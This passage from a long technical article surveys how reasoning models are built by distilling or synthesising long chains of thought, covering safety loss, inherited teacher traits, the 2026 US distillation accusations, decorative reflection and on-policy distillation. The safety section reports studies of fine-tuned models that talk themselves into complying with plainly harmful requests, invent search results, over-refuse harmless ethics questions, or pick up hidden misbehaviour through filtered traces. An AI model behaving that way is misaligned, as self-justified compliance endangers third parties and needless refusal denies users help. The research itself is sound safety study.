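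Weaker students gained much less. Qwen3-8B-Base improved by only 2 points on LiveCodeBench, and the 1.7-billion-parameter model barely improved on any test and got worse on some. InternLM2.5-20B, which is larger but weaker than Qwen3-14B, did well with the mathematics traces but learned little mathematics from Countdown.

Ren and colleagues also trained Qwen3-14B-Base with GRPO on the same problems for the same number of updates, and SFT did better on all five reasoning tests. They did not match total compute, so the result does not show that SFT is better in general. Still, the old slogan seems wrong for long traces when the student is capable and trains for long enough, though it may describe small students fairly well. The experiments started from base models, so they do not show how much an instruction-tuned model would forget.

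### Loss of safety training

Better reasoning can come with a greater willingness to answer harmful requests. In an early test of this, described in the second part of *O1 Replication Journey*, researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on 10,750 Chinese and English examples of mathematical reasoning derived from o1, then asked it 600 safety questions from three datasets. The share of safe responses fell only from 94.3% to 93.0% overall, but on one dataset, WildSafety, the model gave 11 fewer safe responses out of 200.

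The model improved slightly on Flames, another of the datasets. Many of the questions in Flames can lead a model to give useful but unsafe answers. In one example, a user asks about keeping and charging an electric bicycle in a building's corridor. The original model recommended locks and surveillance, while the fine-tuned model began with the risk of fire.

Results on factual questions were also mixed. Accuracy on the general questions of ChineseFactEval fell from 69.1% to 62.7%. The model sometimes wrote as if it were using a search engine, which it did not have, and invented the results. However, when a question contained a misleading answer, the model resisted it slightly more often, rising from 89.7% to 92.7% of the time.

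Later studies found much larger losses of safety. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, gave 313 plainly harmful requests to a range of open reasoning models, including s1.1 and DeepSeek's distilled models. The models they were built from complied with less than 5% of the requests, while the reasoning versions complied with 60% to 95%. The reasoning models often produced a justification for complying before they answered. Asked how to steal customers' card details, for example, one model assumed that the user was a security professional testing a shop's defences, although nothing in the request suggested this.

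The models could still recognise harmful requests. When Yong and Bach asked them to classify the same requests, they labelled 95% to 99% as unsafe. s1.1 had not copied its excuses from its training data, because the 1,000 traces contained none of the usual phrases, such as "maybe the user". Measurements of s1.1-7B's internal activity suggest that training on reasoning had made it more compliant in general, and that each excuse then made the model represent the request as less harmful.

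Some of the affected models were trained with reinforcement learning rather than distillation, so distillation is not the only cause. The size of the effect is also uncertain for DeepSeek's distilled models, because most of them started from base models without safety training and so had less safety behaviour to lose. The s1.1 model is a clearer case because it started from an instruction-tuned Qwen model.

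Ren and colleagues provide the best evidence that long reasoning itself contributes to harmful responses. They compared students trained on their mathematics traces with students trained on the same solutions without the reasoning. Harmful responses increased far more with the full traces for all three base models tested. Excuses like those above appeared in 67.3% of responses after training on the full traces, 31.0% after training on the solutions alone and 6.3% before either kind of training. Ren and colleagues suggest that the student has learned to persist through obstacles and treats its own refusal as one of them.

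This may explain why the Flames score rose while the other results were poor. Extra reasoning helps when a danger is easy to overlook. When a request is plainly harmful, a brief refusal is enough, and further reasoning mostly gives the model chances to justify complying. The first test used a much larger student model, which could also have affected the result.

In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning models with matched instruction-tuned models on a broader set of behaviours. The safety score of models distilled from stronger teachers fell from 80% to 20% on one set of adversarial prompts. Models fine-tuned on reasoning traces produced about three times as much toxic text as their counterparts, even when instructed not to.

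Yet these fine-tuned models also refused 83% of harmless questions about right and wrong, up from 0.5%, while answering 26% correctly. Those shares add up to more than 100%, so the categories must overlap or use different totals, and the exact figures should be read with caution. Even so, the training seems to have made the models worse at deciding when to refuse, not just more permissive.

A small amount of data may repair the damage to safety. Yong and Bach added just 50 examples of reasoning about safety to the s1.1 training data. The resulting 7-billion-parameter model refused more than 95% of harmful requests and kept its reasoning ability. *ThinkSafe* (2026) uses safety examples generated by the student, because those written by another model can weaken the student's reasoning. A safety classifier, Llama-Guard-3-8B, removes unsafe responses before training.

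### Other traits of the teacher

Some traits inherited from the teacher are easy to see. In *How distillation is used today*, Nathan Lambert says some Chinese models tend to call themselves Claude because they were fine-tuned on Claude's output. A developer can remove most of this by searching the traces for the teacher's name.

Some problems leave no visible sign in the data. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues made a model prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. Student models fine-tuned on the numbers also came to prefer owls, although the data never mentioned them. The researchers then had a model that had learned to behave badly write chains of thought for mathematics problems. Students trained on these picked up some of the bad behaviour, even after the researchers had filtered out wrong answers and anything visibly objectionable.

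The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models, so it is a smaller concern when a Qwen or Llama student learns from R1. It is more relevant when a developer trains a model on traces from a related model, as DeepSeek did when it used R1-Zero's traces to start training R1. Filtering the text does not reliably help, so the safest course is to check the teacher's behaviour before using its traces.

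### The limits of a teacher

Most students trained only by SFT have remained behind their teachers. DeepSeek's best distilled model, for example, finished about 7 points behind R1 on AIME 2024. The second part of *O1 Replication Journey* warns that a student cannot surpass its teacher, but this is not a strict rule. A teacher that solves a hard problem once in ten attempts can still supply a correct trace, and a student that learns from enough such traces might solve similar problems more reliably. Reinforcement learning can then improve the student further.

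The researchers' "bitter lesson" was mainly about how distillation affects researchers. They feared that it would reward quick results and that young researchers would learn to write clever prompts instead of working from first principles. They also suspected that many groups were distilling o1 without admitting it. To encourage openness, they gave each attempt to reproduce o1 a score out of 100 for how fully it disclosed its data, methods and results. Four of the five outside projects scored 20 or less. The researchers gave their own work 79, the highest score, although they too had withheld the details of how they distilled o1.

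A developer needs access to a teacher's reasoning, but many closed models show only a summary of it or nothing. Lambert argues that a closed model's output is much harder to train on without the reasoning behind it. Open models such as R1 avoid this problem, and the strongest model is often not the best teacher anyway.

Lambert also thinks distillation now matters less to the final performance of leading open models. It is useful for giving a model its first examples in a new field, such as research-level physics, but developers then do much more work, including extensive reinforcement learning. If so, the teacher's ability limits the student's initial performance more than its final performance.

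### Terms of use and the US accusations

Distillation is not illegal, as Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) notes. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' output to build competing models, so a developer who distils their models may be in breach of contract.

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, published a joint advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of taking billions of tokens from US models since at least late 2024. The agencies say this violated the US developers' terms and was probably done with the Chinese government's knowledge. The US government had already accused Chinese developers of improper distillation, but in less detail. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but they object to the scale and the unauthorised access,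 and they describe distillation as the core of these companies' strategy.

China rejected the accusations the next day. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry called them groundless and threatened countermeasures if the US acted on them. The ministry described distillation as a common and neutral technique, and added that some US companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry credited China's progress to the country's own work. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The commerce ministry's general defence of distillation leaves open how much of it these companies had done, and on what terms.

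The NSA, CISA and FBI list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3. But R1 was released in January 2025, more than six months before either of those models, so they could have contributed only to later versions. DeepSeek says that R1's first long traces came mainly from R1-Zero.

The agencies also say Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably came too late to affect K3. This makes it difficult to judge how much distillation contributed to particular models, though it does not rule out large-scale copying.

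US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying Chinese developers "can never get ahead of us" because they distil US models, ABC News reports. This is the same ceiling argument, and it too would hold only if Chinese developers did nothing but imitate. DeepSeek, however, trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning without any example traces.

The NSA, CISA and FBI advise US companies to detect suspected distillation, share information about it and subtly alter their responses to the suspected accounts. Altered responses could make closed teachers less reliable for anyone who trains on their output, including researchers flagged by mistake. Rejection sampling would remove altered traces that end in a wrong answer, but not those with damaged reasoning and a correct answer. Such damage could matter a good deal, since shuffling the steps in QwQ's traces removed the benefit of training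 on them.

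## Problems with synthesised data

A developer who synthesises reasoning traces can choose what each one contains and doesn't have to copy a reasoning model's habits. However, the pipeline has to create doubts, mistakes and corrections deliberately, which causes most of its faults.

### Checks that change nothing

Suppose a shop cuts a price by 20% and then raises it by 20%. A trace with a useful check might read:

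> The cut and the rise are both 20%, so the price is back where it started. Let me test this on a price of 100. The cut gives 80, and 20% of 80 is 16, so the price ends at 96. It has fallen by 4%.

A trace with a decorative check might read:

> The price ends at 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96 of the original, so it has fallen by 4%. Wait, let me make sure this is right. Yes, a fall of 4% is correct.

The test on 100 produces a new number, which could agree or disagree with the answer so far. The "Wait" passage checks nothing, so it could not have changed the answer. A check that confirms an answer can still be useful, since the test on 100 would have been just as sound if the first sentence had been correct.

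*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured how often reflection, where a model checks an answer it has already reached, changes that answer. This is easier to measure than whether reflection could have changed it. The study used a language model to find each point where a response reached an answer, then compared successive answers. Across eight reasoning models and five mathematics benchmarks, over 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and in most cases fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. The text after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

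This method misses corrections that come before the first answer. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also looked at checks on intermediate results, and found that 85% to 95% of them only confirmed earlier work. Models also reflected more often on MATH-500 than on the harder AIME problems. Stopping checks early when past experience suggested they were unnecessary cut token use by up to 20% without reducing accuracy.

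*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) comes closer to identifying which reasoning steps are decorative by estimating how much each one affects the model's final prediction. Over 30% of the steps that Kimi-K2.6, a large Moonshot model, wrote on MATH problems had almost no effect.

All these figures come from reasoning models, so distilled traces must contain decorative reflection as well. A model trained on constructed traces can also check the wrong thing, as in a sample response from T1 that Hou and colleagues published. The problem asks for the smallest sphere that could hold any box with a surface area of 54 and a volume of 23, so the solution depends on the box with the longest diagonal, but T1 looks for the shortest. It finds two candidate boxes and works out only one, which happens to have the longer diagonal and so gives the right answer. It then considers other dimensions and orientations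 but never returns to the second candidate, although doing so would have exposed the mistake. T1 wrote this after reinforcement learning, so the constructed traces may not have caused the mistake.

The way a pipeline asks for a check also matters. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *S2R*, found that ordinary models tend to check an answer by solving the problem again. They built some traces with this kind of check and others by telling a model to verify the answer without re-solving the problem. Students trained on each kind then judged their own first answers on MATH-500:

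| Student | Right answers accepted, re-solving | Right answers accepted, not re-solving | Wrong answers caught, re-solving | Wrong answers caught, not re-solving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 87.3% | 77.3% | 67.0% | 78.2% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 90.2% | 76.2% | 67.4% | 70.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 91.2% | 82.8% | 56.7% | 68.0% |

Students that checked an answer by re-solving the problem were more likely to accept it, whether or not it was right. Ma and colleagues therefore chose checks that do not re-solve the problem. If 80 of 100 first answers are right, Qwen2.5-Math-7B would catch about two more errors with these checks but wrongly reject about seven more right answers. The change is worthwhile only if the student usually returns to the right answer after rejecting it.

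### Training on more or less reflection

Training on reflection can improve student models even if most of the reflection changes nothing. Kang and colleagues cut reasoning models' traces after the first answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, and trained students on the resulting sets. They kept the total number of tokens equal, so the set with the most reflection covered only half as many problems as the set with the least. Students trained on the most reflection still scored about 4 points higher than those trained on the least. Almost all of the gain came from better first answers, and later corrections added only 0.3 points.

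They also varied the share of traces in which reflection corrected a wrong answer, from none to all. The students' accuracy differed by at most 1.7 points, and their chance of correcting a wrong answer stayed between 3.6% and 5.9%. This weakens the case for deliberately building wrong-to-right traces. However, traces in the "none" group could still contain corrections made before the first answer, so students trained on them may have seen more corrections than the label suggests.

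Kang and colleagues suspect that reflection helps because it shows the student model several ways to solve the same problem. If so, a check written into synthesised data should use a different method even when it confirms the answer, because "Yes, this is correct" alone would teach the student nothing. This would also explain why the DLCoT pipeline could delete repeated attempts of the same kind from R1's traces with little loss.

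### Traces that all read alike

Pipelines also tend to produce uniform text. Chae and colleagues got straight-line reasoning from GPT-4o when they gave it no example outlines, and some of T1's merged traces contain lists of approaches. Example outlines address the first problem and rewriting addresses the second, though a rewriting model that always receives the same instructions may just replace one formula with another.

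Ma and colleagues varied the structure of their traces according to difficulty, including one to four attempts depending on how often the student solves the problem. After training, the students made more attempts on harder problems, whereas the reasoning models in the studies above reflected more on easier ones.

Training on traces with a rigid format can reduce accuracy but help with later reinforcement learning. In *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models*, Han, Di and colleagues (2026) put each answer, critique and revision in its own labelled section. Fine-tuning on these traces lowered Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's average over eight benchmarks from 34.1 to 26.5. But the labels let them reward the first answer, the critique and the revision separately during reinforcement learning, which raised the average to 39.8. For all three students they tested, the final score was only 0.8 to 1.3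 points higher than after distillation from Qwen3-32B followed by ordinary GRPO, but the responses were also shorter, by nearly half on MATH-500.

### Learning to make the mistakes

A trace that corrects an error has to contain one, and ordinary SFT trains the student to write it. Masking removes the wrong step from the loss:

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

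where $m_t$ is 0 for tokens in the wrong step and 1 for all others. In the useful price example, masking would cover the first sentence. The student would still read it as context for the test on 100, but would not learn to produce it. Masking is easier with synthesis than with distillation, because a pipeline that assembles labelled attempts already knows which ones are wrong.

Developers differ in which answers they mask. Han and colleagues mask wrong first answers, Liu and colleagues' dual-phase method masks all first answers, and Ma and colleagues mask every attempt except the last. Liu and colleagues found that their student model made few deliberate mistakes. They attribute this to their equal mix of right and wrong first answers, but the masking could be just as responsible.

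Direct tests of masking have given conflicting results. When Han and colleagues removed masking, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored lower on every benchmark. But Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, found it unnecessary. They trained models from scratch on computer-generated school mathematics problems. Before each step of a solution, a program inserted, with a fixed probability, a wrong step followed by a marker meaning "go back". They trained all the models on the same number of tokens.

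| Chance of an inserted error | Average accuracy, no masking | Average accuracy, errors masked |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91.8 | – |
| 5% | 93.3 | 93.1 |
| 10% | 94.9 | 94.8 |
| 20% | 96.2 | 96.3 |
| 50% | 97.5 | 97.7 |

More errors gave better results, and masking made almost no difference to accuracy. At an error rate of 20%, models trained without masking went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average. They had learned to correct mistakes without learning to make many, because a right step was still the most likely continuation. This can be true even at an error rate of 50%. For example, if a step has two right versions and eight wrong ones, each right version appears 25% of the time and each wrong one about 6%.

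Models' natural mistakes are less evenly spread, because a model often repeats the same error on the same problem. One wrong step can therefore be more likely than any right one. This may be why masking helped in Han and colleagues' experiment, although the two experiments differ in many other ways.

Ye and colleagues also found that it is hard to teach a model to correct its errors after pre-training. A model trained only on error-free solutions did not learn to do so when fine-tuned with LoRA, with or without masking. Fine-tuning all the parameters worked, but needed about as much data as training from scratch. LoRA had worked well for teaching Qwen2.5 from QwQ's traces, probably because Qwen2.5's pre-training data already included some self-correction.

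The errors can be simple. Ye and colleagues took a later step from a correct solution, inserted it too early as a "mistake", then returned to the proper step. This worked nearly as well as carefully designed errors, and it does not require a language model.

Unmasked mistakes may also matter less when reinforcement learning follows. In *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, students that started from incorrect traces followed the same trends as those that started from correct traces on all but one task. When the researchers paired traces with the wrong problems, however, reinforcement learning became extremely ineffective. Errors in relevant reasoning therefore appear to do much less harm than reasoning about a different problem.

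Ma and colleagues combined several remedies: the student's own mistakes, checks that do not re-solve the problem, more attempts on harder problems, and masking. They compared students trained on their traces with students trained on an equal number from QwQ-32B-Preview, using average accuracy over seven mathematics tests. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 59.3 with the constructed traces and 58.4 with QwQ's, and Qwen2-7B-Instruct scored 42.4 and 42.0. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did better with QwQ's, at 39.5 against 36.7. These results are among the best for synthesis, but each student had only 3,000 to 5,000 traces, and small students often learn poorly from so few long traces.

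### Losing the hard problems

Rejection sampling favours problems that the pipeline solves easily. If a model solves one problem in 80% of attempts and another in 5%, the easier one supplies 16 times as many correct traces.

The same thing can happen when developers choose problems for reinforcement learning. Hou and colleagues sampled 16 responses per problem and kept only problems that the model solved at least once but less than 30% of the time. This removes easy problems, as intended, but it can also remove hard problems that the model can sometimes solve. If the model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, there is a 44% chance that all 16 responses will be wrong.

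Liu and colleagues propose to keep sampling unsolved problems. They note that DeepSeekMath-7B, an older 7-billion-parameter model, can solve 90% of MATH-500 within 100 attempts. But extra attempts don't help with problems the model never solves, and they produce more lucky guesses. If a faulty method gives the right answer 1% of the time, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one trace with the right answer. An answer check would accept that trace, just as it would accept T1's confused solution to the box problem.

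Distillation has the same bias towards easier problems, but a stronger teacher solves more of the hard ones. It is unclear how much this bias hurts performance. Yu and colleagues' student models learned well from problems they could already solve. In *LIMO*, harder problems helped more, but they also resembled the test problems more closely.

### Borrowed reasoning and the cost of building

Synthesis is meant to free developers from existing reasoning models, but several pipelines still depend on them:

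| Traces | Taken from a reasoning model |
|---|---|
| Long CoT Collection | 1,000 outlines and token counts from o1 |
| Constructed set of Yeo and colleagues | Reflections from o1-mini, and a list of actions based on o1-preview |
| Synthesised set of Du and colleagues, one version | 20 QwQ traces used as examples |
| BOLT | Nothing, since the researchers created the ten examples |
| Dual-phase method | Nothing, since Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote all the text |

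T1's dependence on other models is harder to judge because Hou and colleagues did not name the models in their pipeline. Such dependence can also continue into reinforcement learning, where Chae and colleagues rewarded a model for matching the length of o1-mini's responses.

Using only an outline from o1 means relying on it much less than copying a whole trace would, and each outline supported about 100 new traces. But the borrowed outlines make it harder to attribute a student model's success to the ordinary model that wrote the rest.

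The computing power needed for synthesis and distillation is difficult to compare because developers of synthesis pipelines seldom publish totals. DeepSeek used 5,000 chip-hours to produce its 800,000 distillation examples, or roughly 22 seconds of chip time each, not counting the training of the teacher. Liu and colleagues argue that self-generated data needs less computing power than distillation from a large model. This is plausible per token, since their model has only 7 billion parameters, but a pipeline may need many more model calls for each trace.

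Synthesising long traces can take a lot of computation. T1's method takes eight calls to turn three attempts into one trace: three to solve the problem, three to comment, one to merge and one to rewrite. Chae and colleagues' pipeline gives GPT-4o all the earlier reasoning each time it expands a heading. For a 20,000-token trace in 30 equal steps, GPT-4o would process about 290,000 tokens of earlier text, although storing intermediate results can reduce the computation. Ma and colleagues sampled 60,000 responses to build 3,111 traces for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, or about 19 per trace.

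Han and colleagues stopped at two rounds of correction because the cost of good traces rises rapidly with more rounds. Synthesis avoids the expense of training a reasoning model, but so does downloading an open one, and a single call to that model is simpler and probably often cheaper than eight calls to ordinary models.

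## Methods that combine the two

Traces from a strong reasoning model contain steps that the student model could not have produced, but also a lot of unfamiliar wording. Traces built from the student's own text are easier for it to learn, but it may gain little from them. Several newer methods draw on the strong model's ability while keeping the text close to what the student would write.

### Why closeness matters

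A model gives each possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If the next token in a trace has score *z* and probability *p*, then

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial z} = -(1-p)$$

so SFT pushes the token's score up in proportion to 1 − *p*. The push is 0.1 for a token with probability 0.9, and 0.99 for one with probability 0.01. Over a 5,000-token trace, the pushes add up to 250 if the average probability is 0.95 and to 1,000 if it is 0.8. The model makes these adjustments by changing weights that it also uses for other tasks, so a trace full of unlikely tokens can disturb unrelated abilities.

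In *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), for example, Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on internal documents and mixed in ordinary chat responses to preserve its other skills. Responses written by Qwen3-8B itself preserved its chat skills better than responses from the larger Qwen3-32B.

Differences between the teacher's text and the student's own also cause problems after training. A student trained on a teacher's text learns only from situations that arise in that text. If it then makes a mistake that the teacher never makes, it has to continue from text unlike anything in its training, which makes further errors more likely. Long chains of thought create more opportunities for this to happen.

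Fine-tuning can degrade a model even when the training text is its own. When Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on its own responses, the model became worse at following instructions at every practical learning rate. This may be because each batch is a small sample that differs slightly from the model's overall behaviour, so each update shifts the model a little and the fixed responses gradually stop matching it.

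A trace that the student already predicts perfectly teaches it nothing, so closeness to the student is not enough by itself. In Li and colleagues' experiments, students learned more from gpt-oss traces than from R1 traces, even though the R1 traces were much easier for them to predict. Ideally, a trace would be hard to predict only where the student's reasoning needs to change.

### Rewriting and selecting teacher traces

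The most direct approach keeps the teacher's answer and rewrites the reasoning. For TraceForge, Wang trained a generator on 10,000 conversations with Qwen3.8-Max, a large model from the student's own family. The generator saw each question and answer and learned to fill in the missing reasoning. A second model, the critic, learned to tell generated reasoning from real reasoning, and the generator then trained against it for five rounds. For a new answer, the generator can write four candidates, and the critic selects the one that looks most authentic.

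Training on the rewritten reasoning gave better coding scores than training on Fable 5's own, but Wang ran each setting only once and promotes a service that sells such traces. Wang's other results suggest that a familiar style is not enough. Qwen3.8-Max's own traces have the family style by definition, but the student trained on them and on Qwen3.8-Max's answers scored only 47.0% on HumanEval+ and 24.6% on MBPP+. The student trained on rewritten reasoning and Fable 5's answers scored 21 and 35 points higher. Wang concludes that the teacher's ability still limits the student. However, the weaker student also increasingly fell into repetitive loops, so the traces it was trained on may have had some other fault.

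Selection is simpler than rewriting. A developer can sample several teacher responses to each problem, measure the probability the student assigns to each one, and keep the most likely. The results with R1 and gpt-oss suggest that this measure is not enough on its own, because it also favours padding and routine steps. Rejecting a whole trace can also waste useful data if only a few of its tokens are far from the student's style. A cruder method is to mix long and short traces, which makes the data easier for small students to learn from.

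### Correcting the student's own attempts

Another option is to start with the student's failed attempts and change only what went wrong. Huang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Your Own Mistakes*, call the results micro-reflective trajectories. Take the problem of counting the diagonals of a hexagon:

> Each of the 6 corners has a diagonal to 3 others, so there are 6 × 3 = 18. Wait, that counts every diagonal from both ends. There are 18 / 2 = 9.

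The first sentence is the student's own wrong attempt, word for word. The correction begins immediately after the error. T1's pipeline also joins wrong and right attempts, but it takes them from several models and rewrites all the text.

Huang and colleagues build these trajectories during reinforcement learning, in a method called TAPO:

1. The model writes eight responses to a problem, as in GRPO.
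2. If at least two are right and at least four are wrong, the program selects up to four wrong ones and pairs each with a right one.
3. The model compares each pair, finds the first serious error, copies the wrong attempt up to that point, and writes a correction that continues to the answer.
4. The program checks the new answers and trains the model on both the original responses and the corrected ones.

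Original responses and corrections need separate advantage calculations. Suppose two of the eight original responses are right, so each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If four successful corrections joined the same group, half of the 12 responses would be right and the advantage of each wrong one would fall to −1. Wrong responses tend to be longer, so this extra penalty would push the model towards short answers. Huang and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing corrections only with other corrections.

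They also reduce the influence of unfamiliar tokens in the corrections, using the weight

$$w_t = \exp\left(\log p_t + H_t\right)$$

where $p_t$ is the token's probability and $H_t$ is the entropy at that position. They limit the weight to between 0.01 and 10. If the model is choosing evenly between ten tokens, each has a probability of 0.1 and a weight of 1. If it gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, the unlikely token's weight is only 0.14. The weighting therefore accepts an unlikely token where the model is unsure, but discounts one that contradicts a confident prediction.

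The student was Qwen3-8B with its long thinking mode switched off. Before reinforcement learning, one version had a cold start on 45,000 examples that taught it to analyse and correct its own errors. The scores are pass@1:

| Start and test | Before | GRPO | TAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold start, AIME 2024 | 31.7 | 52.9 | 62.5 |
| Cold start, AIME 2025 | 23.8 | 46.9 | 46.9 |
| Cold start, HMMT 2025 | 14.4 | 28.8 | 31.5 |
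| No cold start, AIME 2024 | 23.1 | 54.6 | 63.1 |
| No cold start, AIME 2025 | 18.5 | 42.1 | 41.3 |
| No cold start, HMMT 2025 | 9.8 | 25.0 | 22.7 |

Huang and colleagues describe the improvement over GRPO as consistent, but only the AIME 2024 gains are large. The other differences are all smaller than one problem out of 30.

Shorter runs of 200 steps give better evidence about the design. TAPO reached 46.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 42.3% for a version that regenerated the whole solution instead of keeping the student's opening. It also led on the other two tests by about 2 to 3 points. Ordinary SFT on the same corrected traces scored 30.6%, slightly below the starting point, and also lowered the other two scores. The corrections helped only when used with reinforcement learning, which rewarded those that worked and penalised those that failed.

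Training on corrections also seems to have improved the model's first attempts. On AIME 2025 problems that the models solved only some of the time, 38.0% of the TAPO model's correct answers involved no reflection, compared with 22.1% of the GRPO model's. The difference in how often attempted corrections succeeded was smaller, at 56.3% for the TAPO model and 51.5% for the GRPO model. Similarly, Kang and colleagues found that training student models on traces with more reflection mostly improved the first answer.

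### Self-distillation with a hint

A model usually solves a problem more reliably when it is given a correct solution. Self-distillation uses this difference to let one model act as both teacher and student. The teacher copy is given a hint, such as a correct solution, and the student copy learns to respond in the same way without it.

Mitra and Ulukus (2025), in *Semantic Soft Bootstrapping*, tested a combined method with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and school mathematics problems. The model answers each problem four times. If some answers are right and others wrong, a program selects a right response and one with the most common wrong answer. The model is then given both and writes a detailed solution that warns about likely mistakes without mentioning the two attempts. The program discards the solution if its final answer is wrong.

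Ordinary SFT would train the student to predict each token of this solution. Mitra and Ulukus instead save the hinted model's probabilities for every possible token at each position, and train the student to match them. The loss uses Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are the same:

$$L = \frac{\tau^2}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}\left(q_\tau(\cdot \mid h, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p_\tau(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

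Here *q* is the hinted model with prompt *h*, *p* is the student, which sees only the problem *x*, and *τ* is a temperature that flattens both distributions. Matching probabilities makes the updates smaller than in SFT. Suppose the hinted model gives a token a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.1. At a temperature of 1, matching pushes the token's score by 0.2, whereas SFT would push it by 0.9.

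From 950 problems, the procedure produced 256 training examples. Training on them for 192 steps on one chip gave these scores:

| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.6% | 0 of 30 |
| GRPO on 2,000 problems | 44.8% | 1 of 30 |
| Semantic Soft Bootstrapping | 55.4% | 4 of 30 |

The AIME gap is only three problems, but the MATH-500 gap is too large to be sampling noise alone. Some of that gap may come from formatting, because the grader accepted only answers in a particular box and every training example ended with an answer in that box. The students' responses did not grow much longer. The method evidently makes a small model's ordinary working more accurate, but there is little sign that it teaches long exploration.

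One reason may be that the hinted model already has the answer and doesn't need to search for it. A student that copies its confidence could learn to skip exploration that the student still needs. Huang and colleagues tested a related method in which the student writes a response without a hint and the hinted copy scores each token. After the cold start, this method scored 4.8 points higher than GRPO on AIME 2024, but 3.6 points lower on AIME 2025 and 4.6 points lower on HMMT.

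### On-policy distillation

In on-policy distillation, the student generates a response to a problem, and a teacher, usually a separate and stronger model, calculates the probability it would have given each token. Training raises the probability of tokens to which the teacher gives a higher probability than the student does, and lowers the probability of the rest.

For a teacher *q* and a student $p_\theta$, training lowers the reverse KL divergence

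$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v} p_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log\frac{p_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{q(v \mid x, y_{<t})}\right]$$

where *v* runs over all possible tokens. A common shortcut considers only the token that the student actually wrote and gives it the advantage

$$A_t = \log q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the advantage is −2.3. If the student gave it 0.3 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the advantage is +0.7. On-policy distillation therefore provides far more detailed feedback than GRPO, which gives every token in a response the same advantage.

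An example from Thinking Machines Lab shows how the scores locate an error. A small Qwen model treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The teacher gave low scores to the tokens that began the misleading steps. It did not penalise the wrong final answer, which followed from the text before it.

"Reverse" refers to the order of the two distributions. SFT on a teacher's traces in effect lowers the forward version, which penalises a student for giving low probability to text that the teacher would write. The reverse version penalises the student for writing text that the teacher would not. It can therefore shift a student towards some of the behaviours it already shows, but it cannot easily introduce one that the student never produces, so developers normally fine-tune on the teacher's traces first.

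The *Qwen3 Technical Report* compares this method with reinforcement learning, starting in each case from a student fine-tuned on teacher outputs:

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on teacher outputs | 55.0 | 55.6 | Not reported |
| Followed by reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| Followed by on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

Reinforcement learning used about 1,400 chip-hours for each point gained on AIME, and on-policy distillation used about 90. The Qwen team also reports that distillation improved pass@64, so it did more than increase the frequency of solutions the model could already produce. As in DeepSeek's comparison, the figures exclude the compute used to train the teacher.

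Thinking Machines Lab repeated the comparison with Qwen3-8B-Base. SFT on 400,000 OpenThoughts3 prompts brought the model to 60% on AIME 2024. On-policy distillation then raised it to 70% in about 150 steps. The company estimates that SFT alone would need about 2 million prompts to reach 70%. It estimates that this would take 9 times as much compute as distillation if the traces already exist, or 30 times as much if the teacher model has to generate them.

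The 2-million figure is extrapolated from the trend in earlier scores, and the ratios cover only the improvement from 60% to 70%. Including the shared first stage reduces the saving to roughly 3.4 times with existing traces and 4.4 times without, which is still substantial.

In another experiment, Thinking Machines trained a teacher from Qwen3-8B-Base with reinforcement learning, then distilled it back into the original model. The student matched its teacher in fewer than 10 steps, while reinforcement learning had taken 70. Because distillation also works with shorter responses and smaller batches, the company estimates that it used 50 to 100 times less computing power. It suggests that most of the computation in reinforcement learning goes into finding a good strategy, and that copying the strategy takes much less. On-policy distillation still depends on that search, but many students can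 learn from the same teacher.

On-policy distillation can also repair damage from fine-tuning. Training on internal documents had lowered Qwen3-8B's IFEval score from 85% to 79%, even with chat responses mixed in. Distillation with the original model as teacher raised the score to 83% without reducing the model's knowledge of the documents. LMSYS (2026) used the method to train a Qwen3.5 student to reason more briefly. The student kept its performance without any reward for correct answers. Both results suggest possible remedies for the side effects of training on copied traces, including overthinking.

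### When the teacher is too different

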